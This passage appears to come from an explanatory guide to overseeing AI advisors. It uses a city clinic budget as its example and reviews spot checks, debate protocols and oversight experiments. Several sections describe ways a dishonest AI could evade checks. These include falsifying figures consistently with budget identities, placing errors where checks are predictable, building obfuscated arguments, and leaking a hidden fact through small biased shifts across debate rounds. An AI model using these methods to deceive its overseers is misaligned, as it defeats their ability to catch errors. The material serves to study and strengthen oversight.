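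The same method works on an AI system that does the checking. In *MBABench*, an earlier version of the benchmark, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) planted 54 errors in seven correct workbooks to test their AI judge. The judge caught 50, but it missed both errors of one kind, in which a formula would point to the wrong cell when copied. An overseer should look at the results for each kind of error separately, because a checker can score well overall and still miss every error of one kind.

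For MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues made a clean example and a faulty one for each of the 109 rules that their AI judge applied, and ran the judge on each example three times. It missed 3.4% of the planted errors and raised one false alarm in 327 runs on clean examples. They then compared the judge's verdicts with human experts' verdicts on 12 workbooks that AI agents had built. On these, it missed 11.1% of the errors, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

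The planted errors may have been easier to find because the researchers made each one unambiguous. They had also adjusted the judge after its first runs on such examples, so it was partly fitted to its test. The same could happen to the finance director's checks if she keeps improving them until they catch every error she has planted. She can ask a colleague to plant errors she hasn't seen, and add real mistakes from the city's old budgets.

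## Spot checks and debate when most parts cannot be verified

Attendance records would have shown the finance director that the number of visits was wrong, but she doesn't have time to check every figure in the plan against outside evidence. She can instead make *spot checks* by fully verifying a few components, chosen so that the advisor can't predict which ones.

### The chance of finding an error

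Suppose a plan has *n* components, *m* of them are false, and the overseer verifies *k* chosen at random. She misses every false one only if all *k* come from the *n* − *m* true ones. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the chance that she finds at least one false component is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

For a plan with 40 components, this gives:

| False components | Chance with 10 checks | Chance with 20 checks |
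|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | 99.8% |

If the finance director is 60% confident in the plan and ten checks then find nothing wrong, her confidence rises to 83% assuming a faulty plan would have four false components, but only to 67% assuming it would have one.

The number of random spot checks an overseer needs to find a false component in a large plan depends on the share of components that are false and hardly at all on the plan's size. If 10% are false, 29 checks will find at least one with 95% probability, whether the plan has a thousand components or a hundred thousand. If only 1% are false, the overseer needs 299 checks.

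### Why identities make spot checks stronger

An advisor that falsifies one number may have to change others to satisfy the identities. Suppose the advisor reports the city's spending after year 1 has ended, and enters staff pay as 4 when it was really 4.8. To leave no residual, it also has to lower total spending from 11.8 to 11, and raise both closing cash and the next year's opening cash from 10.2 to 11. If the report has 40 figures, ten spot checks have a 70% chance of finding at least one of these four false figures, compared with 25% if only staff pay were false.

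The advisor could make fewer changes by adding 0.8 to equipment, which leaves two false figures and a 44% chance. In the notation used for budget identities, a set of errors *e* stays hidden when *Ae* = 0, so the number of false figures is at least the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero *e* that satisfies this equation. The overseer can raise that minimum by adding identities. If she has a table of costs by clinic and by type, and has confirmed the total of every row and column, the advisor must falsify at least three other cells to hide one false cell.

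Only figures with their own evidence count towards *m*. The bank can confirm last year's closing cash, but nobody has a record of spending in year 3, so the finance director can only recalculate that figure.

### What spot checks assume

The finance director should draw the components to verify with a random number generator after the advisor has submitted the final plan, so that the advisor cannot predict the selection. If it could predict that she would verify the ten largest figures, it could put every error elsewhere, and she would find none. To be sure of the four largest, she can verify those and draw six of the other 36 at random. If four of those 36 are wrong, she has a 53% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

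She must also recognise an error when she checks it. If she notices a false component only half the time, her chance of catching at least one of four false components with ten checks falls from 70% to 42%.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what a reviewer who makes mistakes can still conclude. In their example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and draws one at random to check each round. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, that requirement fails no matter what the AI says. With *J* requirements, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a faulty schedule. This holds only if the organiser writes the complete list before the conversation starts and compares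 the answers with records the AI can't change.

If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, a faulty schedule passes *t* checks with probability at most (1 − *c*/*J*)^*t*. With *J* = 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to bring this bound below 5%. The number exceeds 100 because each draw can repeat an earlier one. An organiser who never made mistakes could avoid repeats and stop after 95 checks, but repeats give an organiser who does make mistakes another chance to notice a conflict.

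More checks also give a sound plan more chances to fail by mistake. If the finance director does each check correctly 98% of the time, a sound plan could have as little as an 82% chance of passing all ten. She should therefore repeat a failed check before rejecting the plan.

She may also want to follow up on answers that look odd. Zhang and colleagues show that she can do this and still have a guaranteed minimum chance of catching an error if she fixes in advance the probability that each check is random. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of being a random draw from 40 components and otherwise follows her suspicions. Each check then has at least a 1 in 80 chance of catching a single error, even if her suspicions are always wrong.

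### Debate as a directed search

An overseer who checks components at random will mostly check true ones. A critic who knows where the error is could point straight to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to do this. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

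The dispute gets narrower as it goes on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function gives a wrong result. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes only the step that calls a library of existing code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the servers run a different version from the documented one. The judge only has to look up the version number, not understand the rest of the program.

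A debate about the clinics could go the same way. The critic says the city will run out of money in year 3. The advisor defends its total, and the critic disputes staff pay, then the wage, then the date of the pay scale the wage came from. The finance director settles the debate by checking the date on one document.

If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds reduce a 1,024-step argument to a single step. Irving and colleagues used this kind of narrowing to show that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with little computing power could settle questions far too large to work through alone. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic could always find the flaw.

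In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles and found several ways to cheat. A debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion. Forecasts caused a different problem. Suppose the honest debater gives an event a 98% chance and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever forecast looks better afterwards, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers fixed this with a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence heavily when the event doesn't happen.

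### Cross-examination

Vague statements are harder to deal with. Suppose the advisor writes that nurses for the new clinics "will come from existing services". When the critic asks about recruitment costs, the advisor says the city will transfer its own nurses, so recruitment costs nothing. When the critic asks who will replace them, the advisor says it meant nurses hired from other employers. Each answer is reasonable, but they can't both be true.

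*Cross-examination* prevents this. It dates from work at OpenAI in 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The organisers save a copy of the AI system when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent definite claims to challenge, or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

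The finance director does something similar when she asks related questions in separate sessions. Cross-examination adds a critic to choose the questions, and the critic may know much better than she does where a contradiction is likely.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano also found a way to cheat that they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step.

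Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody was able to factor. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime, so it must have prime factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent could reliably identify a false one only if they could factor the number.

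In this case, a judge might notice that the dishonest argument depends on a much harder problem than the honest one. The physics questions in the experiments offered no such clue. To build an obfuscated argument about such a question, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then argues for this claim and repeats the process. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains something false that helps support the wrong answer.

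The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument, and the judge may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Two honest arguments that were only partly expanded already had around 30 steps each, and the debaters' largest disagreement on any final step was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is a lot to ask of a non-expert.

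An argument that needs every step to be true can be doubtful even when each step is very likely. If it has 40 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 67%. A 40-step argument that the clinics will pay for themselves by reducing hospital visits could therefore be wrong even if the finance director finds nothing wrong with any step she reads.

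Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This is the case when the argument is small enough to search, or when it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the critic can win without finding the flaw. The *prover* makes the argument, and the critic, called the *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. The researchers first published the design in June 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected a mistake in one of its central definitions.

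1. The prover answers the main question yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists subclaims that together settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the main question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
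5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the main question, and steps 2 to 4 start again.
6. In the last round, a human judges one small claim directly. The prover gains or loses the gap between the estimator's probability and the human's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* (rho) each round, so an error found late carries a larger penalty than one found early. The prover also earns a small reward at the start, which is larger when the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer.

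Suppose the city can afford the clinics, and the prover says so. Its argument has three subclaims, all true: the grant is certain, the builder's price is firm and the wage is right. If *ρ* is 3 and the debate has one round of subclaims, the stakes are 1/9 for the first answer, 1/3 for the comparison in step 4 and 1 for the human's verdict. The table shows the prover's expected gains against different estimators.

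| What the estimator does | First answer | Comparison | Human's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every claim a probability of 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Starts at 0.3, then accepts subclaims that imply 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Stays at 0.3 and spreads its doubt over all three subclaims | 0.03 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Stays at 0.3 and puts all its doubt on the wage | 0.03 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

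The estimator's loss is lowest when it reports its true estimates. If it rates the plan low but the parts high, comparing the ratings exposes the contradiction. If it rates the parts low too, the prover picks the part where the estimator's error is largest, and the human judges that part.

Suppose the prover has written an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator labels the conclusion false and assigns each subclaim a 0.9 chance of being true. The prover must then pick one subclaim and claim that 0.9 is too low or too high. If it chooses "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. "Too high" does no better. The estimator therefore keeps the prover from gaining on average without finding the false subclaim.

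### Stable arguments and what the proof guarantees

The protocol works for an honest prover only if the prover's argument is *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the question is whether a majority do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, each would have a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would be certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with 40 subclaims that must all be true has a *ρ* of 40.

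If *d* is the number of rounds of subclaims, the main theorem makes two promises:

- An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim, earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing than the prover, as long as each round has few subclaims.

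A prover that is right 60% of the time can earn only about 60% of the reward an honest one can, so it does best by telling the truth. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol is safe to use on an argument that might be unstable.

But the protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are sound, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The clinic plan is fragile because it ends year 3 with only 1 in cash, so a small overrun in building, pay or equipment would make it fail. A plan with a larger reserve would be easier to defend. Fragile arguments also slow training. With one round of subclaims, the guaranteed reward is 1/16 when *ρ* is 4 but only 1/1,600 when *ρ* is 40.

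An overseer can't rely on the result of a single debate, because the guarantees concern averages over many questions. They describe what a developer's training would reward, not whether a particular plan is sound. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a real problem. Developers would have to find out whether ordinary training produces an estimator as good. The computing the estimator may need also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round.

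### Checking a single advisor

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which must be truthful. An overseer might have only one system, or two that make the same mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the second system with spot checks. It assumes that the conclusion is *ε-robust*, meaning it stays the same if at most a fraction *ε* of the answers behind it are wrong. The paper's most efficient protocol for this case has three parts.

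1. The AI writes down every question and answer that its conclusion depends on, and sends a short cryptographic code computed from the whole list. It can't change an answer later without the code giving it away.
2. It proves that the conclusion follows from the answers on the list. The overseer can check this proof without reading the list.
3. The overseer picks some answers at random, has the AI reveal them, and verifies each one.

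If a conclusion can survive errors in a fraction *ε* of the answers, the number of answers an overseer has to verify is proportional to 1/*ε* and doesn't depend on the length of the list. For example, a conclusion that can survive errors in 5% of the answers can be wrong only if more than 5% are wrong. In that case, 20 random checks would catch an error about 64% of the time, and 59 checks would catch one 95% of the time.

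A city could do a simpler version without cryptography. The advisor would file its full list of figures and sources with the city clerk, and a spreadsheet would recalculate the conclusion from that list. The finance director would then draw her sample.

Chen and colleagues suggest making more conclusions robust by adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps less if those people tend to make the same mistakes. Some conclusions also remain fragile. If every answer has to be right, the overseer has to check them all, and other researchers have proved that no single-system protocol can avoid this for all problems.

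Chen and colleagues also describe an exception in which one check is enough, however fragile the conclusion. It applies when a simple formula, a polynomial of low degree, produces all the true answers and the AI has to commit to a formula of the same kind. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line is wrong almost everywhere, and checking one random point will almost certainly expose it. Identities link the figures in a budget in a similar way, but here the link is so strong that a single false answer would force nearly all the others to be false. Few parts of a city's plan are regular enough for this exception to apply.

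### What a correct verdict leaves open

An advisor can win a debate honestly and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that points to poor maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to suspect poor maintenance, which nobody examined.

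In a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, the debater reports a probability each round and shifts it slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, an honest cross-examiner has no grounds to object, and the debater wins about as often as it would without them. But the information the shifts carry about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until the transcript reveals most of that fact. The model measures only what the transcript reveals, not whether a human judge would notice it or change their mind.

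Their partial remedy lets the cross-examiner object to a pattern across reports as well as to a single report. The method averages the debater's errors over a window of recent rounds, keeping track of their direction, so honest errors tend to cancel while a steady bias remains. The smallest detectable bias shrinks with the square root of the window's length, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal a bias a tenth as large as one round can. However, the judge has to verify more reports.

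The finance director can use the same idea. She could excuse a single estimate that is 2% below past bills, but if all 30 of the advisor's estimates for one builder are low by about that much, she should ask why before she awards the contract. She should also ask what evidence the advisor left out, because averaging the estimates can't reveal selective omissions.

### When components are matters of judgement

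All these methods end with somebody correctly checking a small claim. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that real problems always divide into such claims. They write about AI systems that do safety research and then assess whether the next AI system is safe, but their two main objections also apply to a city's plan.

Some parts remain matters of judgement however finely the overseer divides them. She can look up a wage, but she cannot look up whether experience with clinics in a richer city is relevant to hers, and experts may disagree. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims with a definite truth value. The spot-check formula assumes that the overseer will recognise an error when she looks at it, but with other claims she may not. Training can make this worse, because if developers reward an AI system for work that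 human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

The other objection is that correct parts may be combined into a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain and correlated parts.

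Suppose the clinic plan names three backup funders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand. If all three get their money from the same provincial budget, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Even if the finance director verifies each 10% figure, the plan could still understate the risk of all three refusing by a factor of 100. She has to check the assumption of independence as a separate component of the plan and ask what single event could make all three refuse.

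Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a problem is still useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, though they consider it an open question how often that is true of the research they discuss. It is clearly true of much of a clinic budget.

### Dividing up the clinic plan

The finance director can start by grouping the plan's components according to how she could verify them. Suppose she can check 28 of the 40 against records, such as contracts or payroll entries, while eight depend on long arguments and four are matters of judgement.

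She should draw her ten spot checks from the 28 components. If four of those are false, she has an 85% chance of finding at least one, compared with 70% if she draws from all 40. The checks don't test the other 12 components, so the result shouldn't raise her confidence in them.

For the eight arguments, she can ask a second AI system to act as critic and name the step it most doubts and the document that would settle the matter. If the critic says only that something must be wrong somewhere, she should ask the advisor for a shorter argument or for evidence that doesn't depend on every step. Experiments are needed to measure how often people reach the right answer with such help.

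For the four judgements, she can get independent views from people with relevant experience. If they disagree, the plan should show what happens under each view. For example, if they disagree about whether patients will switch from the hospital to the new clinics, the city could build two clinics first and count the visits before funding the other four.

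## How human and AI judges perform in oversight experiments

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges more than *consultancy*, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer, right or wrong. In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested judges who could read everything the debaters could, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies and reports new experiments with 507 people.

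### People judging a debate

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

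Each participant picked the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. Everyone then chose again.

The table also shows the results of combining several debate readers' choices by majority vote, or by a vote that gives more weight to confident readers. The *p*-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the method made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

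| Method | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The percentages in the first two rows fit groups of 92 and 80 people. In the debate group, 38 people were right at first and 53 afterwards. In the consultancy group, the number fell from 41 to 39.

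These results are better evidence that debate improved its readers' answers than that it beat consultancy. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, but with so few people, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24 points. The debate group also started unusually low, at 41%. People who guess are right about half the time, so the group's score would tend to rise towards 50% on a second try even if the debate taught it nothing.

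Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, and found that only 61.3% were right. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were right more often, at 75.0%, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A finance director who has read a debate about the clinic plan and feels unsure should therefore look for a document before she decides.

In groups that read a debate and then discussed it, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, but the discussion brought no further gain (62.2%). If the finance director asks colleagues to help her judge a dispute, she should collect each person's verdict and confidence before anyone speaks.

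It is also unclear whether a debate about one part of a plan, such as the wage, helps the finance director judge another part, such as the number of visits. A separate group read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

### AI judges with the same debates

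Carro and colleagues then had AI models judge the debates. The results below are for models that were not told what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | under 0.01 |

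Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved with debate, and Gemma, a very small model, fell to the level of guessing. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts from their training, so they could learn little from the debate and could be misled by it. Consultancy could also reduce accuracy, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told each model to start from a true or a false view of the subject. Accuracy then began near 50%. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to argue from the assigned view and to give it up if the debate was convincing enough. A model that kept a false view may only have been following the first instruction.

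Panels of AI judges did worse when they had to agree. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and decided by majority vote, they were right 49.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a discussion that had to end in consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. In discussions without forced consensus, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

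Panels of seven judges drawn from several companies' models did better, rising from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Those judges were also given different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models, but the result fits the evidence on correlated errors. An overseer who wants a panel of AI reviewers shouldn't build it from copies of one model and then ask them to agree.

### When the judge can check the answer

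In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a judge who didn't know the facts could only weigh one side's word against the other's. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges a task they could partly check themselves. A strong model wrote a program or answered a logic puzzle, and a weaker model, shown both the problem and the answer, had to label the answer right or wrong. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with test cases or hidden solutions to determine which answers were right.

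In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend a false statement. Here, the critic was a second copy of the strong model, which read the answer and decided whether to agree with it. In the consultancy condition there was no critic, and the model that wrote the answer argued for it alone.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most answers are right.

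| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | under 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | under 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 0.93 |

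The size of the gain depended partly on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

In the three pairs that improved, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. This helps an overseer more than rejecting fewer right answers would, because an overseer would usually rather send back a sound plan than approve a faulty one.

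Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the critic-judge pairs that improved and those that didn't. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. When the smaller gpt-oss model reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, because it quoted the critic instead of checking.

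This explanation is based on only five pairs, so it is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The finance director can easily test it for her own case by giving a possible critic some old budgets with known errors and seeing whether it finds mistakes that she missed. When the critic then says that the clinic plan uses an outdated pay scale, she should open the pay scale herself.

An overseer may not need a long debate. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed on the verdict 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. These figures cover only single verdicts. The experiment didn't test whether rebuttals help when training a model, where they might still be useful.

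Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with long-term planning, where no test suite can settle who is right, but they leave that for later work. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Letting people edit the plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied something closer to a plan audit. They gave 248 people an AI agent, built on GPT-3.5, that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Each person did six tasks. About half the participants could edit the plans before the agent started, by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent took it, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

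The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. A range in the table shows the results for the two groups that had that version of the plan.

| Task | Original plan's score | Average score after editing | People who trusted the unedited plan |
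|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones. Being able to edit a plan didn't help them tell the difference. In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

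Editing also lowered the average score slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because three of the six plans already had the top score and any change could only lower it. But editing made the flawed repair plan worse and clearly improved only the plan for the currency trades.

That plan had a structural fault because it put both trades into a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never completed the task with the unedited plan, and editing raised its success rate to 10–13%, although a tutorial had explained the rule and the screen had a button for splitting a step. A short program that counted the actions in each step would have caught the fault every time.

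Watching the agent work helped with a different fault in the Japan trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded 3–6% of the time when it worked alone, and 22–23% when people could correct each action. For the clinic plan, this is a reason to fund the first two clinics and compare their costs with the budget before committing the rest. Across all six tasks, however, success rates ranged only from 47% to 56%, and neither kind of involvement made a reliable difference. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating.

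These results come from an old model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on newer models and found that 44% had largely stopped being true. A current model would probably not write the faulty currency plan. The finding about trust may stay true for longer because it concerns people. A flawed plan from a better model could be even harder to recognise.

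He and colleagues let people change the plan themselves, but a finance director doesn't have to. If she thinks the wage is wrong, she can check the payroll and send the plan back with the evidence. If she typed in a new figure herself, she could damage a sound plan, and she would have to find every other figure that depends on it.

### Deferring to an advisor that is usually right

Most overseers know that their advisor is usually right, which makes it tempting to agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in this position. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, then questioned a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers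 had asked it directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time (95% interval 68% to 74%) after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, so on average people would have done better to accept all of them.

People were much less accurate when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. Each person had one such question, and people reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases (38%). The overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that the chatbot had answered correctly.

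Suppose a finance director with the same rates reviews 100 plans, of which 75 are sound. She would send back about 9 of the 25 faulty plans and about 13 of the sound ones. She would make fewer mistakes if she approved everything, but her review is still worth having if approving a faulty plan costs the city more than about one and a half times as much as sending back a sound one. That is usually the case, because a delay of a few weeks costs much less than clinics the city can't afford to run.

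Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how people got past the chatbot's errors. In 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time and stuck to it. Another 12 had explanations such as a lucky slip or the person already knowing the answer. In the remaining 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or did both.

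This is the closest these experiments come to testing consistency checks, and it gives some support for asking an advisor related questions. But the 40 conversations cover only about a fifth of the chatbot's errors. There is also no comparison group told not to look for contradictions, so it is unclear from the count how much the method helped. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

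Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This made them less inclined to adopt its view, and they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement in their answers was not reliably larger. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison of cases where the chatbot was wrong, so that benefit is less certain than the main results.

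### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

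The group with the list was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the group without it. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the list did slightly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The researchers then changed the instructions and added a bonus for right answers, and the difference disappeared.

Experts judged that, for each question GPT-4 got wrong, at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the items would, so people had to choose among them without knowing which were useful. The finance director will face the same difficulty if the advisor suggests how to check its own clinic plan.

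Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Careful research may therefore make an overseer more confident in a mistake. She can partly guard against this by first writing down what she would expect to find if the plan were wrong. For the wage, that might be a payroll entry above 0.11.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

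That method works only while people have information that the model lacks. This advantage shrinks as models acquire more general knowledge, but it lasts longer for local facts. The finance director can see the city's payroll and call the funder, but the AI advisor can do neither unless somebody gives it access.

### Choosing between research proposals

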